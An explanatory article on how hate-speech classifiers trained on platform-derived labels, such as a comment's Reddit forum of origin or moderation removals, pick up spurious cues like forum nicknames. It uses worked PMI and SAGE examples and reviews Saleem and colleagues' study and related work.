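# Spurious features and annotation artifacts in hate-speech classifiers trained on platform-derived labels

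## How platform labels train a hate-speech classifier

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, such as a comment on a web forum, is hateful. Platforms use classifiers to block comments or to choose which ones human moderators should see first. Social scientists run them on millions of comments to measure how much hate speech a forum contains and whether the amount changes after some event. Nearly all classifiers are trained on a large collection of comments, each labeled "hateful" or "not hateful". A learning algorithm finds the words and patterns that go with each label.

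Having people read and label comments is slow and expensive, so researchers have often counted a comment as hateful because it came from a certain forum or because a moderator removed it. A *platform-derived label* like this comes from something the platform or its users did, not from an annotator's reading of the text for hate. These labels cost almost nothing, and platforms produce millions of them. But a classifier can predict them well by using features that have little to do with hate, such as the forum's name, its in-jokes or the subjects its members like to talk about.

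### Hate speech and supervised classifiers

There is no agreed definition of hate speech. Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Web of Hate* that most legal and academic definitions describe speech that expresses or promotes hatred of people because of a characteristic they share. They use the term "hateful speech" for speech in which the speaker expresses hatred of people because of their group identity, and they leave out intent because expression is easier to detect. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, use a stricter definition. The message must spread hatred, incite violence or threaten people's freedom, dignity or safety, and its target must be a protected group or someone attacked for belonging to one. The two definitions differ on real cases. Saleem and colleagues treat fat people as a target group, but the list of protected characteristics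 that Ramponi and Tonelli adopt (age, disability, race, religion, sex and several others) does not include body size.

Dataset builders don't agree on a definition of hate speech either. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive language and found that 23 had no definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 had their own. These differences matter because deciding that a cue is irrelevant to hate requires some view of what hate is.

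Hate-speech classifiers learn from platform labels through *supervised classification*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this as learning a mapping from an input to one of a fixed set of classes, using a training set in which every document already has its class. Here, the *positive class* holds the examples labeled "hateful", and the *negative class* holds the rest. A *cue* is any word or pattern in the text that the classifier uses to predict the label.

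Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how a word becomes a cue for a label. The algorithm counts how often each word occurs in each class. To classify a new comment, it starts with the overall odds of the positive class and, for each word, multiplies them by the ratio of the word's frequency in the positive class to its frequency in the negative class. A word that is a hundred times as frequent in the positive class multiplies the odds by a hundred, whatever the word means. Modern neural networks weigh words in combination and are far more accurate, but their training also rewards any pattern that helps predict the label.

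Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the labels on comments left out of its training data. A *false positive* is a comment that the classifier flags as hateful although its label is "not hateful". *Precision* (P) is the share of flagged comments that are labelled "hateful", and *recall* (R) is the share of comments labelled "hateful" that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Accuracy is misleading when hate is rare. If 3% of comments are hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 97% of the time but has a recall of zero. Researchers with limited data often use *cross-validation*. They split the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been used for testing, and average the results.

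All these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. Jurafsky and Martin define precision and recall with human judgements in mind. If the labels are forum names instead, a precision of 0.9 means that nine in ten flagged comments came from the chosen forum. A racist comment from anywhere else counts as a mistake if the classifier flags it. Cross-validation doesn't reveal this problem, because all ten parts come from one collection, and a forum nickname that helps on nine of them will help on the tenth.

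### Reddit and its two layers of moderation

Much of the research on platform-derived labels uses the discussion site Reddit. More than 130 million people visit it each day, according to Van der Sar in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Registered users post items and comment on them in *subreddits*, forums that each have their own subject, members and rules. Researchers like Reddit because these forums have clear boundaries and because Reddit users have published bulk copies of most of the site's comments, going back to 2006.

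Volunteers do most of the moderating on Reddit. They write their subreddit's rules and remove content that breaks them, with help from user reports and from Automod, a tool that matches specific words, phrases or patterns. A newer tool, the Rules Hub, uses large language models to judge whether a comment violates the intent of a rule. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Reddit tested it in over 700 communities, and that moderators who opt in decide whether it only flags comments or also removes them. A removal on Reddit can therefore come from a person, a word filter or a language model.

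Reddit itself has authority over the volunteers and can close a whole subreddit. In June 2020 it adopted a rule banning communities and users that promote hate "based on identity or vulnerability" (Fortune, 2020). It closed more than 2,000 subreddits at first and had closed nearly 7,000 by late August (The Star, 2020). Di Lizia and Shevchenko note in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the June ban closed forums but did not remove their members, who could go on commenting elsewhere on the site. Reddit also closes forums for reasons unconnected with hate. Van der Sar counts 118 subreddits that it banned for repeated copyright infringement in the first half of 2026. Someone therefore has to sort a list of banned subreddits before it can be used as a list of hateful ones.

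### Three sources of labels

A *forum-of-origin label* marks every comment from a chosen forum as hateful. Saleem and colleagues, who believed they were the first to try this, chose three subreddits devoted to degrading Black people, fat people and women. They collected every available comment from these forums (350,851, 1,577,681 and 51,504) and used 460,000 random Reddit comments as negative examples. They based the method on a long line of sociolinguistic research holding that communities form around shared ways of speaking. They argued that if a group exists to denigrate others, its way of speaking is a form of hateful speech, and that a researcher can observe membership of the group without interpreting the comments.

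A *moderation label* records a removal, rejection, block or ban. Wang and colleagues found that all but one of the datasets with millions of entries consist of comments taken wholesale from a platform, with its moderation decisions as labels.

The remaining source is human annotation of comments selected using platform signals or keywords. People read these comments for hate, so the labels are not platform-derived, but the sample is not random. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 73 used keyword or hashtag searches, 26 collected posts to particular pages, forums or accounts, and 25 collected posts by particular users, with many datasets combining methods. Selection can associate a subject or an author with the hateful label even if every annotator labels every comment correctly, and some of the best evidence about misleading cues comes from such datasets.

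Paying people to label randomly drawn comments is impractical because hate is rare. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, which means reading over 33,000 random tweets to find a thousand hateful ones. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or about 52 cents a tweet. At that rate, labeling the nearly two million forum comments of Saleem and colleagues would have cost around a million dollars. Rahman and colleagues set their workers a detailed task, and a simpler one would cost less, but labeling that many comments would still be very expensive. A keyword search finds hateful posts much faster but misses any hate that does not use the listed words.

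Annotators also disagree. Saleem and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which coders of different races agreed only 33% of the time when asked to identify racist tweets. Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets settled such conflicts by majority vote and that nine discarded the disputed items, which tends to remove the hard cases. Labeling comments by their source forum looks attractive by comparison, because it is clear whether a comment came from that forum.

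Labelling every message from a hateful forum as hateful can mislabel most of them. Ramponi and Tonelli reuse a random sample of messages from a white supremacist web forum, which human annotators had labelled. Excluding messages that the annotators skipped or could judge only from context, 1,192 of 10,448 were marked as hateful, about 11%. A label based on the forum of origin would have marked all 10,448 as hateful. The proportion will differ from forum to forum, and may well be higher in a subreddit that exists purely for abuse. Saleem and colleagues accepted from the start that some of what they labelled as hateful was ordinary chatter, and thought the size of the dataset made up for it. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the mislabelled messages have in common.

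### Artifacts, spurious features and a worked example

An *annotation artifact* is a regularity in a dataset's labels that arises from the way people collected or labelled the data. A *spurious feature* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes speech hateful, so it fails on other data. An artifact becomes a spurious feature when a classifier uses it, and a classifier does not necessarily use every artifact in its training data.

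Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal condition for an artifact. Let Y be the label and A some attribute of the text, for instance whether it contains a particular word. Then the attribute value a and the label y form an artifact if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

The condition is that comments with the attribute carry the label more or less often than comments in general. This describes only the data. Ravuru and Srivastava separately test whether a trained model relies on the attribute by editing texts.

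A common way to measure how far a word departs from equality is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. For a word w and a class c,

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ] = log₂ [ P(c | w) / P(c) ].

The score is zero if the word and the class occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits.

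Suppose a researcher builds a training set from 10,000 comments from a hateful forum, all labelled "hateful", and 10,000 random comments from the rest of the platform, all labelled "not hateful". The members' nickname for their forum appears in 400 of the forum comments and 4 of the random ones. A racial slur appears in 900 of the forum comments and 20 of the random ones. These numbers are invented.

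| Cue (invented data) | Forum comments | Random comments | Share labelled "hateful" | PMI with "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum nickname | 400 | 4 | 400/404 = 0.990 | 0.986 bits |
| Slur | 900 | 20 | 900/920 = 0.978 | 0.968 bits |

Since half of the comments are labelled "hateful", P(c) is 0.5. The nickname's score is log₂(0.990/0.5) = 0.986, which is higher than the slur's score of log₂(0.978/0.5) = 0.968. A naive Bayes classifier would also give the nickname more weight. If the two halves of the data contain the same number of words, one appearance of the nickname multiplies the odds of "hateful" by about 100, and one appearance of the slur multiplies them by 45. The classifier would almost certainly label the comment "does anyone remember when [nickname] had a different banner?" as "hateful".

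Suppose the classifier is then applied to the whole platform, where one comment in a thousand comes from the forum. In a million comments, the nickname will appear in about 40 from the forum and about 400 from elsewhere. Ten in eleven comments with this supposedly near-perfect cue therefore come from outside the forum, where people may be complaining about it or sharing news of its closure. The slur also appears mostly outside the forum, in roughly 2,000 comments compared with 90 inside it, but many of those 2,000 will be hateful wherever they were posted. The table does not include this difference between the two words.

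PMI also ignores how often a word occurs, a weakness that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) stress in *Competency Problems*. A misspelling that appears once, in a forum comment, gets 1 bit, the highest score possible in this example. They propose a significance test that accounts for frequency. On the invented numbers, it ranks the slur (z = 29.0) above the nickname (z = 19.7), reversing the PMI order. But both z-scores are far above any usual threshold, so the test would report both words as artifacts.

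### Why correlation with the label is not enough

The slur meets the formal condition just as the nickname does, but few people would want a hate-speech classifier to ignore it. Researchers looking for artifacts therefore also use their own judgement. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for misleading words in 25,000 tweets that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It excluded every word in a lexicon of hate terms, on the grounds that such words do indicate toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava filter out attributes that cover so much of a class that they probably define it.

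Ramponi and Tonelli divide the words that correlate with the hateful label into those they judge "authentic", which may carry useful information about hate in any dataset, and those they judge "spurious", which no one would expect to. They count slurs and words like "kill" as authentic. The spurious words include *identity terms*, which name a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", and miscellaneous words like "people" or the retweet marker "RT" that became predictive through quirks of the platform or the period.

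*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) counts a feature as spurious only if it correlates with the label and the label is invariant to it. The label is invariant to a word if changing that word, and nothing else in the sentence, never changes the correct label. Any correlation between the two must then come from somewhere else. For example, if restaurant reviewers mostly like the pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with a positive label. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. The nickname in the invented dataset is spurious in this sense, because replacing it with the name of a knitting forum would not change any reader's mind about whether the comment about the banner is hateful.

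The test needs some care with forum-of-origin labels. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label, as when an annotator reads a sentence and decides. A forum-of-origin label is instead caused by where the comment appeared, so rewording the comment cannot change it. Measured against such a label, every word would be spurious, including slurs. The test therefore has to use the judgement of a reader who applies a definition of hate speech, but the platform-derived label was meant to replace that judgement.

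Gardner and colleagues would reject any attempt to sort correlations between single words and labels into spurious and legitimate ones. They argue that all such correlations are spurious in any task that requires understanding language, because meaning comes from words in combination. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic, and that a slur can occur in a news report, in a complaint about abuse, or in the speech of people who have reclaimed it. A classifier that flags the slur regardless of context will silence some of the people it should protect. This is a serious point, but Eisenstein replies that single words are uncorrelated with the label only under a perfect balance that real language almost never has. He uses a toy grammar to show that even a mild imbalance in how often positive and negative reviews use negation makes single words correlate with the label. Since nearly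 every word fails Gardner and colleagues' criterion, researchers cannot use it to decide which words to worry about.

For hate-speech classifiers, Eisenstein's criterion seems the more useful of the two because it separates the nickname from the slur. As he says, it requires knowledge of the subject, so its results depend on how hate speech is defined, which is disputed. Ramponi and Tonelli count swear words as authentic. But under Saleem and colleagues' definition, swearing at a football result is not hateful, and a classifier that relies on profanity would be using a spurious feature.

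### Random noise and changes of domain

Saleem and colleagues describe the harmless chatter in their hateful forums as noise, which suggests random error, but random error is a much milder problem. Suppose annotators mistakenly flip a random fraction ε of the labels, regardless of the text. If P is the share of comments with a given word that should be labeled "hateful", the share that end up with that label is ε + (1 − 2ε)P. With one label in ten wrong, a word at 98% drops to about 88%, and a neutral word at 50% stays at 50%. Random errors weaken good cues but create no new ones, apart from chance correlations that fade as the dataset grows. More data largely makes up for these errors.

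Collecting more data in the same way does not remove an artifact. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased collection. A collector draws examples from a pool in which a word is equally common in both classes. Whenever an example containing the word has a negative label, the collector throws it back with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the expected share with a positive label is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is zero, two thirds if r is one half, and close to 1 as r approaches 1. The nickname in the worked example behaves as if r were 0.99. Ten times as many comments would only bring the estimate closer to the same wrong value. Mislabelled chatter from a hateful forum causes the same problem because it is not a random draw from everything people write online. The comments share the forum's nickname, jokes and regular subjects,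 so each one trains the classifier to treat these as signs of hate.

A change of *domain*, meaning a move to another platform, period or target group, is a separate problem from artifacts, although the symptoms look alike. A classifier that learned only real slurs from flawless labels will still do badly on a platform whose users have invented new ones. An artifact causes errors even when the domain stays the same. If people read a new batch of comments from the same platform and month, they will find the classifier's mistakes over the nickname. The two problems are related, however. Eisenstein observes that how often words occur together changes between settings far more readily than what the words mean, so a correlation that rests on frequency alone is likely to be among the first to fail when the domain changes.

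For this reason, researchers use the *cross-dataset test*, in which they train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, where artifacts specific to the first no longer help. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the classifier may have relied on artifacts, but the test alone cannot show how much of the fall comes from them and how much from real differences in how people on the two platforms express hate.

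## The forum a comment came from as its label

Saleem and colleagues argue for labelling comments by their forum of origin on the grounds that some forums openly exist to express hatred of a group and that every community has its own way of speaking. They conclude that a classifier that recognises how members of a hateful forum speak also recognises hateful speech. On this view, a forum is a valid source of training data if "all participants gather for the understood purpose of degrading a target group".

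### The experiment

Saleem and colleagues chose the most active hateful forum they could identify for each target group: r/fatpeoplehate, the anti-women forum r/TheRedPill and an anti-Black forum with a slur in its name. They also collected comments from three "support" forums for the same groups: r/racism (9,778 comments), the weight-loss forum r/loseit (658,515) and the women's forum r/TwoXChromosomes (66,390).

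They removed web addresses, numbers, punctuation, very common words such as "the", and comments by Reddit's housekeeping bots. They then treated each comment as an unordered collection of single words. Each word had a *tf-idf* weight, which rises with the word's frequency in the comment and falls with the number of comments that contain it. They trained three standard algorithms on these weights: naive Bayes, support vector machines and logistic regression, which learns a weight for every word and adds the weights up.

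The main test used ten-fold cross-validation on all the comments from a hateful forum and an equal number of random Reddit comments. (r/fatpeoplehate had 1.58 million comments and the random set only 460,000, so the study must have used fewer forum comments or more random ones in that case.) The three algorithms performed almost identically. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression. Guessing would score 50% on the balanced data.

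| Comments from the hateful forum compared with | Black people | Fat people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Reddit comments | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Comments from a support forum | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Voat: similar forum against random comments | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Other websites: hateful site against a general message board | 0.82 | not tested | 0.77 |

The classifiers distinguished the forum's comments from random Reddit comments with precision between 0.82 and 0.87 and recall between 0.73 and 0.75, so they missed about a quarter of the forum's comments.

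Saleem and colleagues also trained classifiers on keyword data for comparison. They used three methods to extract 30 keywords from each hateful forum, then labeled random Reddit comments as positive if they contained at least one keyword and negative if they contained none. These classifiers did much worse on Reddit, with accuracies from 0.53 to 0.70.

That comparison favors the classifiers trained on forum labels, because the test was to pick out comments from the hateful forum and only they had trained to do that. Some of the keywords were also poor. One method used the words most typical of a forum's topics, and the top fifteen for r/fatpeoplehate include "time", "work" and "week". Even so, the keyword classifiers did at least as well in one test. On mgtowhq.com, a website for men who have sworn off relationships with women, their accuracies were 0.77 to 0.79, against 0.77 for the classifier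 trained on forum labels. This result contradicts Saleem and colleagues' claim that forum labels did better in every case.

### The best case for forum labels

The most persuasive results are the hateful comments that only the forum-trained classifier caught. Saleem and colleagues examined these for the anti-Black forum and found many without slurs. One calls Black people animals. Another, "Are they going to burn their own town again? Yawn.", doesn't name its target. No keyword list would include "town" or "yawn". People who share a hatred for years develop ways of expressing it that outsiders would not think to search for, and a sample of everything they write will contain these expressions.

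Forum labels would be more credible if people reading the comments agreed with the classifier. Saleem and colleagues did not test this, but Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues (2020) did for a similar kind of label in *Countering hate on social media*. They studied German Twitter, where members of Reconquista Germanica, an organised group that promoted a nationalist party, put identifying badges in their profiles. Garland and colleagues labelled 4.7 million tweets from 2,120 members as hate, and another 4.3 million from accounts linked to an opposing group, Reconquista Internet, as "counter speech". They removed some of the most obvious signs of membership by deleting hashtags and usernames from the text.

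The resulting classifier told the two groups apart with an F1 score of 0.76. The score rose to 0.98 when the classifier could abstain on doubtful tweets, but it then abstained on about 85% of the tweets. Garland and colleagues also had 55 people rate 5,000 tweets on a five-point scale from "very likely counter speech" to "very likely hate speech". These ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.94.

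This is good evidence that group labels can produce scores that track human judgement, at least when the group is openly hateful and its opponents supply the other class. But 0.94 probably overstates the agreement on individual tweets, because the published plot averages the ratings over narrow bands of classifier score, and averages nearly always correlate better than single cases. The scale also ran from one political camp to the other, so a rater who put any nationalist slogan towards the "hate" end would agree with the classifier, even if the slogan attacked no one. Garland and colleagues acknowledge that not all the members' tweets were hateful, which is why they let the classifier abstain.

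### Declared hatred and ordinary conversation

It is easy to show that the purpose of r/fatpeoplehate was hatred. Saleem and Ruths (2018) report in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* that its rules allowed "absolutely no fat sympathy" and that it had almost 150,000 subscribers at its peak. The anti-Black forum's purpose was plain from its name. r/TheRedPill is less clear, since nothing in its name indicates hatred of women.

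It is harder to show that every participant shared the forum's purpose. Saleem and Ruths counted 42,354 accounts that commented in r/fatpeoplehate in the two months before Reddit closed it. For their own study, they kept only the 13,916 that commented there more than in any other forum, partly to exclude people who had come to argue. The other two thirds may well have enjoyed the mockery too, but a forum-of-origin label applies to their comments whether or not they did.

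Committed members of a hate forum also talk about other things. The white supremacist forum where annotators found only about 11% of messages hateful was Stormfront, and the "messages" were single sentences. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues built the dataset for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) by sampling evenly from 22 sub-forums. The sub-forums with the least hate were about education and homeschooling, social gatherings, and youth issues. One hateful sentence makes a post hateful, so the share of hateful posts must be higher than 11%. But posts averaged only about two sentences, so at most about a quarter of them would be hateful, even if every hateful sentence were in a different post.

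De Gibert and colleagues defined hate speech strictly, as a deliberate attack on a group motivated by the group's identity. They did not count a sentence in which a member said he had long hated a particular Black comedian, although the annotators assumed that race was the reason. A looser definition would give a higher share of hate speech, and a forum with no homeschooling section presumably would too. Nobody has measured this share for the three forums that Saleem and colleagues used, because they designed their method to avoid annotation.

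### Every forum has its own way of speaking

There is strong evidence that communities have recognisable language, but this is also true of communities that are not hateful, which weakens the case for using the forum as a label. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, tried to identify which forum a Reddit discussion came from. They used eight ordinary forums, such as r/fitness and r/askscience, and a ninth class that pooled several others. Their best model kept about 850 words, mostly common ones, and replaced every other word with its part of speech. It identified 86.5% of discussions correctly, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The best topic-based model reached only 71.1%.

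Khalid and Srinivasan (2022), in *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities*, went further in separating style from subject. They took forums about politics, travel and television on each of Reddit, its competitor Voat, and the anonymous message board 4chan. They described the text using 262 measurements of features such as readability, punctuation and grammar, and left out those that might reveal the subject. A classifier using only these measurements identified the right forum 96% of the time. Vocabulary also varies between forums. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) found that forums about technology, hobbies and video games tend to have more words of their own than other forums do.

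An accuracy of 0.8 in recognising r/fatpeoplehate is therefore roughly what one might expect for a fitness forum of the same size. Accuracy would be lower on single comments than in these studies, because Tran and Ostendorf classified whole discussions and Khalid and Srinivasan classified a month of comments at a time. Even so, a classifier's success at recognising a forum is not evidence that the forum's language is hateful.

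### Marking the classifier with its own labels

The argument is weakest in its last step, from recognising a hateful forum to recognising hateful speech. Saleem and colleagues labelled their test comments by source forum, just as they had labelled their training comments, so an accuracy of 0.81 means only that the classifier identified the source of 81% of the comments correctly.

Saleem and colleagues defend their use of precision by saying that, in their test data, only comments from the hateful forum should be hateful. But when they inspected the errors, they found that some of the "false positives" for the anti-Black forum were racist comments posted elsewhere on Reddit. Most of the false positives were not racist, and Saleem and colleagues blame these on off-topic banter in the positive class. Most of the forum comments the classifier missed were harmless, such as a complaint that IP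 bans are easy to get around and an expression of surprise that the website Digg was still running. They conclude that the classifier is probably better than its scores suggest.

That is partly fair, since the classifier was right not to flag the remark about Digg. But anyone on Reddit could have written that remark. Harmless comments full of the forum's own nicknames and running jokes resemble the rest of the forum, so the classifier would probably flag them. The test would count those flags as correct because the comments did come from the forum, so inspecting the errors would never reveal this kind of mistake.

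The clearest warning comes from Saleem and colleagues, who trained a classifier on one hateful forum and tested it on another that targeted a different group.

| Trained on hatred of | Tested on hatred of | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | Fat people | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Black people | Women | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Fat people | Women | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Fat people | Black people | 0.54 | 0.23 |
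| Women | Black people | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Women | Fat people | 0.60 | 0.41 |

These results are only a little better than guessing. Saleem and colleagues were not surprised, because hateful conversations are about their targets, and they recommend training a separate classifier for each target. Some of the failure certainly has nothing to do with artifacts, since slurs for Black people don't help a classifier find insults about weight. The test shows, without proving that the classifiers relied on artifacts, that they had learned very little about hatred in general, such as the contempt and dehumanising language that all three forums presumably shared. A classifier that uses only single words may not be able to learn much of that anyway.

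### What the support forums and Voat can rule out

A classifier could recognise r/fatpeoplehate simply because its members talk about weight. The support forums can test this, because their members discuss the same subjects with very different attitudes. Saleem and colleagues extracted the fifteen most characteristic topic words from each forum, and r/fatpeoplehate and r/loseit shared thirteen, including "weight", "calorie" and "diet". The published list for r/fatpeoplehate contains no insults. The classifier still told the two forums apart with an accuracy of 0.85, so it must have used more than the topic.

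However, the classifier could have told the forums apart without detecting hate. Khalid and Srinivasan could distinguish three travel forums from one another by style alone, although none of them was hostile to travel. Style in their sense probably mattered less here, because Saleem and colleagues removed the punctuation, the word order and most of the small grammatical words. But jargon and forum names remained, and those alone could separate two communities that share a subject. A useful control would have been to train a classifier to distinguish two friendly weight-loss forums. If it also reached 0.85, the result for r/fatpeoplehate would be very weak evidence that the classifier had detected hate.

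For this test, Saleem and colleagues trained new classifiers with support-forum comments as the negative class, an early use of matched negatives. They did not count how many r/loseit comments would be flagged by the classifiers trained against random comments, which are the ones they tried on other platforms. If "calorie" appears in the hateful training examples but rarely in the random ones, a classifier trained on them is likely to flag dieters' comments.

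The classifier scored 0.74 to 0.82 on Voat, in a test meant to show that the method works beyond Reddit. A classifier that depended on some peculiarity of Reddit would have failed. But the three Voat forums had the same names as the Reddit ones, so their nicknames and much of their slang would have carried over, and some of the same people probably used both. Saleem and colleagues collected the Voat comments between July 2015 and January 2016, just after Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, found 1,536 members of r/fatpeoplehate whose exact usernames also existed on Voat. A matching username does not prove that the person is the same, but with so many matches, a large overlap seems likely.

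The independent websites are a better test because they had different names and were not copies of the Reddit forums. The scores of 0.82 and 0.77 suggest that the classifiers did not depend mainly on forum names. But the negative examples came from a general message board, so a classifier that flagged any discussion of race, or any complaint about women, could have done well.

The tests on support forums make it unlikely that the subject alone explains the classifier's performance, and the tests on the websites make it unlikely that forum names alone do. But no single test excluded both explanations, so a classifier could have passed them all by using jargon in tests where the subject was the same and subject matter in tests where the jargon differed.

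### How SAGE finds a forum's distinctive words

Saleem and colleagues did not publish the weights their classifiers gave individual words. The best available evidence of what distinguishes these forums comes from Chandrasekharan and colleagues, who studied Reddit's 2015 decision to close r/fatpeoplehate and the same anti-Black forum. To measure hate speech before and after the closures, they built lists of hateful words, starting from the words most typical of the two forums.

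Those words are hard to find by comparing frequencies. Subtracting a word's frequency on Reddit as a whole from its frequency in the forum ranks words like "and" highest, because a small relative change in a very common word is a large absolute difference. Dividing the two frequencies amounts to using PMI, which favours very rare words.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues used a method called SAGE, the Sparse Additive Generative Model, which Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011) introduced in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*. It starts from the frequency of every word in a background collection and asks how far a particular forum departs from it. The probability of word w in forum k is

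P(w | k) ∝ exp(m_w + η_kw),

where m_w is the logarithm of the word's background frequency and η_kw is the forum's deviation from it. A deviation of zero means that the forum uses the word as often as everyone else, apart from a small adjustment to make the probabilities add up to one.

SAGE assumes that deviations are zero unless the data give good reason to think otherwise. The best estimate of η satisfies

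observed count − expected count − η/τ = 0.

The expected count is the number of occurrences that the model predicts with the deviation included, and the last term pulls η back towards zero. A small τ means a strong pull. Suppose that a forum's nickname appears 400 times where the background frequency would predict 40, and a misspelling appears once where it would predict 0.1. Both are ten times as common as expected, so without the pull both would have η = ln 10, or about 2.30. With τ fixed at 1, the nickname stays at 2.30 but the misspelling drops to 0.78. Four hundred occurrences easily outweigh the pull, but a single one does not. (These numbers are invented.)

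SAGE itself estimates τ separately for each word, which reduces most deviations to exactly zero. When Eisenstein and colleagues used it to classify newsgroup posts, at least 90% of the deviations were zero. The remaining words are both unusually common in the forum and frequent enough for the difference to be reliable. But SAGE uses no information about hate, so for a knitting forum it would produce a list of knitting terms.

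### From a hundred words to twenty

Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared 1.2 million posts from r/fatpeoplehate and 327,000 from the anti-Black forum with a random sample of Reddit posts, using only text from before the first closure. They kept the 100 words with the highest SAGE scores for each forum. The forums' names ranked at or near the top of both lists.

They took this as a sign of "face validity", meaning that the method visibly worked as intended. That was reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted words typical of a forum, and a forum's name is highly typical of it. But the result is a problem for anyone who trains a classifier on forum-of-origin labels, because some of the best cues for the label are names, which are of little use for recognising hate anywhere else.

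Two raters then checked each word on the automatic lists by reading ten random uses from across Reddit and judging whether people mostly used it for hate speech. A third rater broke ties. Only 23 of the 100 words passed for the anti-Black forum and 18 of the 100 for r/fatpeoplehate. The raters agreed closely, with scores of 0.875 and 0.893 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that has a maximum of 1.

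Most of what the automatic list would have counted as extra hate speech came from words that the raters had rejected. Before the closures, words on the automatic list made up a larger share of what r/fatpeoplehate members wrote than of what similar Reddit users wrote, by 0.70 percentage points. With the filtered list, the gap was 0.13 points, so the rejected words accounted for about four fifths of the automatic list's gap. For the anti-Black forum, the gaps were 1.17 and 0.40 points, so the rejected words accounted for about two thirds. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) later built word lists from these two forums and two others, and again kept only the words that human raters scored as likely to be hateful.

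Chandrasekharan and colleagues produced word lists and did not train a hate-speech classifier on the forums, so their results do not show that any classifier relied on a forum's name. Saleem and colleagues' classifiers probably did to some extent, because they used single words from the same two forums and the paper's clean-up steps, as described, did not remove names. But names cannot explain most of the classifiers' accuracy, since they found about three quarters of each forum's comments and surely only a small fraction of those mentioned the forum.

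### Evidence of hate or evidence of the forum

The words that the raters rejected included "fph", the usual abbreviation of r/fatpeoplehate. People outside the forum had good reasons to mention it, both before and after the closure. Before it, the moderators of r/fatpeoplestories, a forum for anecdotes about fat people, wrote "We are NOT FatPeopleHate". Afterward, Saleem and Ruths observed members of r/loseit discussing the end of a forum that had abused people like them. A classifier that treated the name as hateful would flag these victims' comments. Someone could still use the abbreviation as an insult, for example by writing "one for fph" under a stranger's photograph, but the photograph and the intention to mock would make that comment hateful, because the abbreviation by itself is evidence only of the forum.

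"IQ", "welfare" and "cellulite" are more difficult. Chandrasekharan and colleagues removed them because people on Reddit often use them in other ways, though they noted that the words do play a part in racist arguments and fat-shaming. A claim that Black people have low IQs is hateful on any definition used here, and "IQ" is an essential part of it, but the hatred lies in how the words are connected. A classifier that adds up separate weights for single words cannot represent that connection, so it can only slightly raise the hate score of every comment that mentions IQ. A model that reads words in combination could treat "IQ" as evidence of hate in the racist claim and ignore it in a question about a school test. It would need enough harmless examples to learn the difference, but a forum-of-origin label would mark even a harmless question about IQ as hateful if someone posted it in the racist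 forum.

Some forum jargon, such as coined insults, is hateful. Members of r/fatpeoplehate invented or popularised several names that liken fat people to large animals and objects. An annotator who doesn't know the forum might not recognise these names as insults. But they express contempt wherever people use them, so it is useful for a classifier to learn them from the forum. Asking raters how people use a word across the whole platform is a sensible way to tell such insults from nicknames. Ten examples are enough for clear cases, although a word that is hateful in half its uses could be rated either way.

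Sometimes the forum does change what a word means. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) gives the example of a slur for transgender people that is also an abbreviation for a car's transmission. On a forum for Honda owners, it almost certainly means the transmission. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, but here they used the forum's name as an additional input and took the labels from annotators, who read 39,811 Reddit comments selected because each contained a slur.

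Adding the forum's name to the input of BERT, a neural network that reads words in context, raised its accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.3%. The change corrected 1,364 mistakes and introduced 1,067 new ones, and about 94% of predictions stayed the same. The name helped most with slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed, where the share wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 40%. So the forum's name carries some information about whether a comment is abusive, but nearly all the information the classifier used came from the text.

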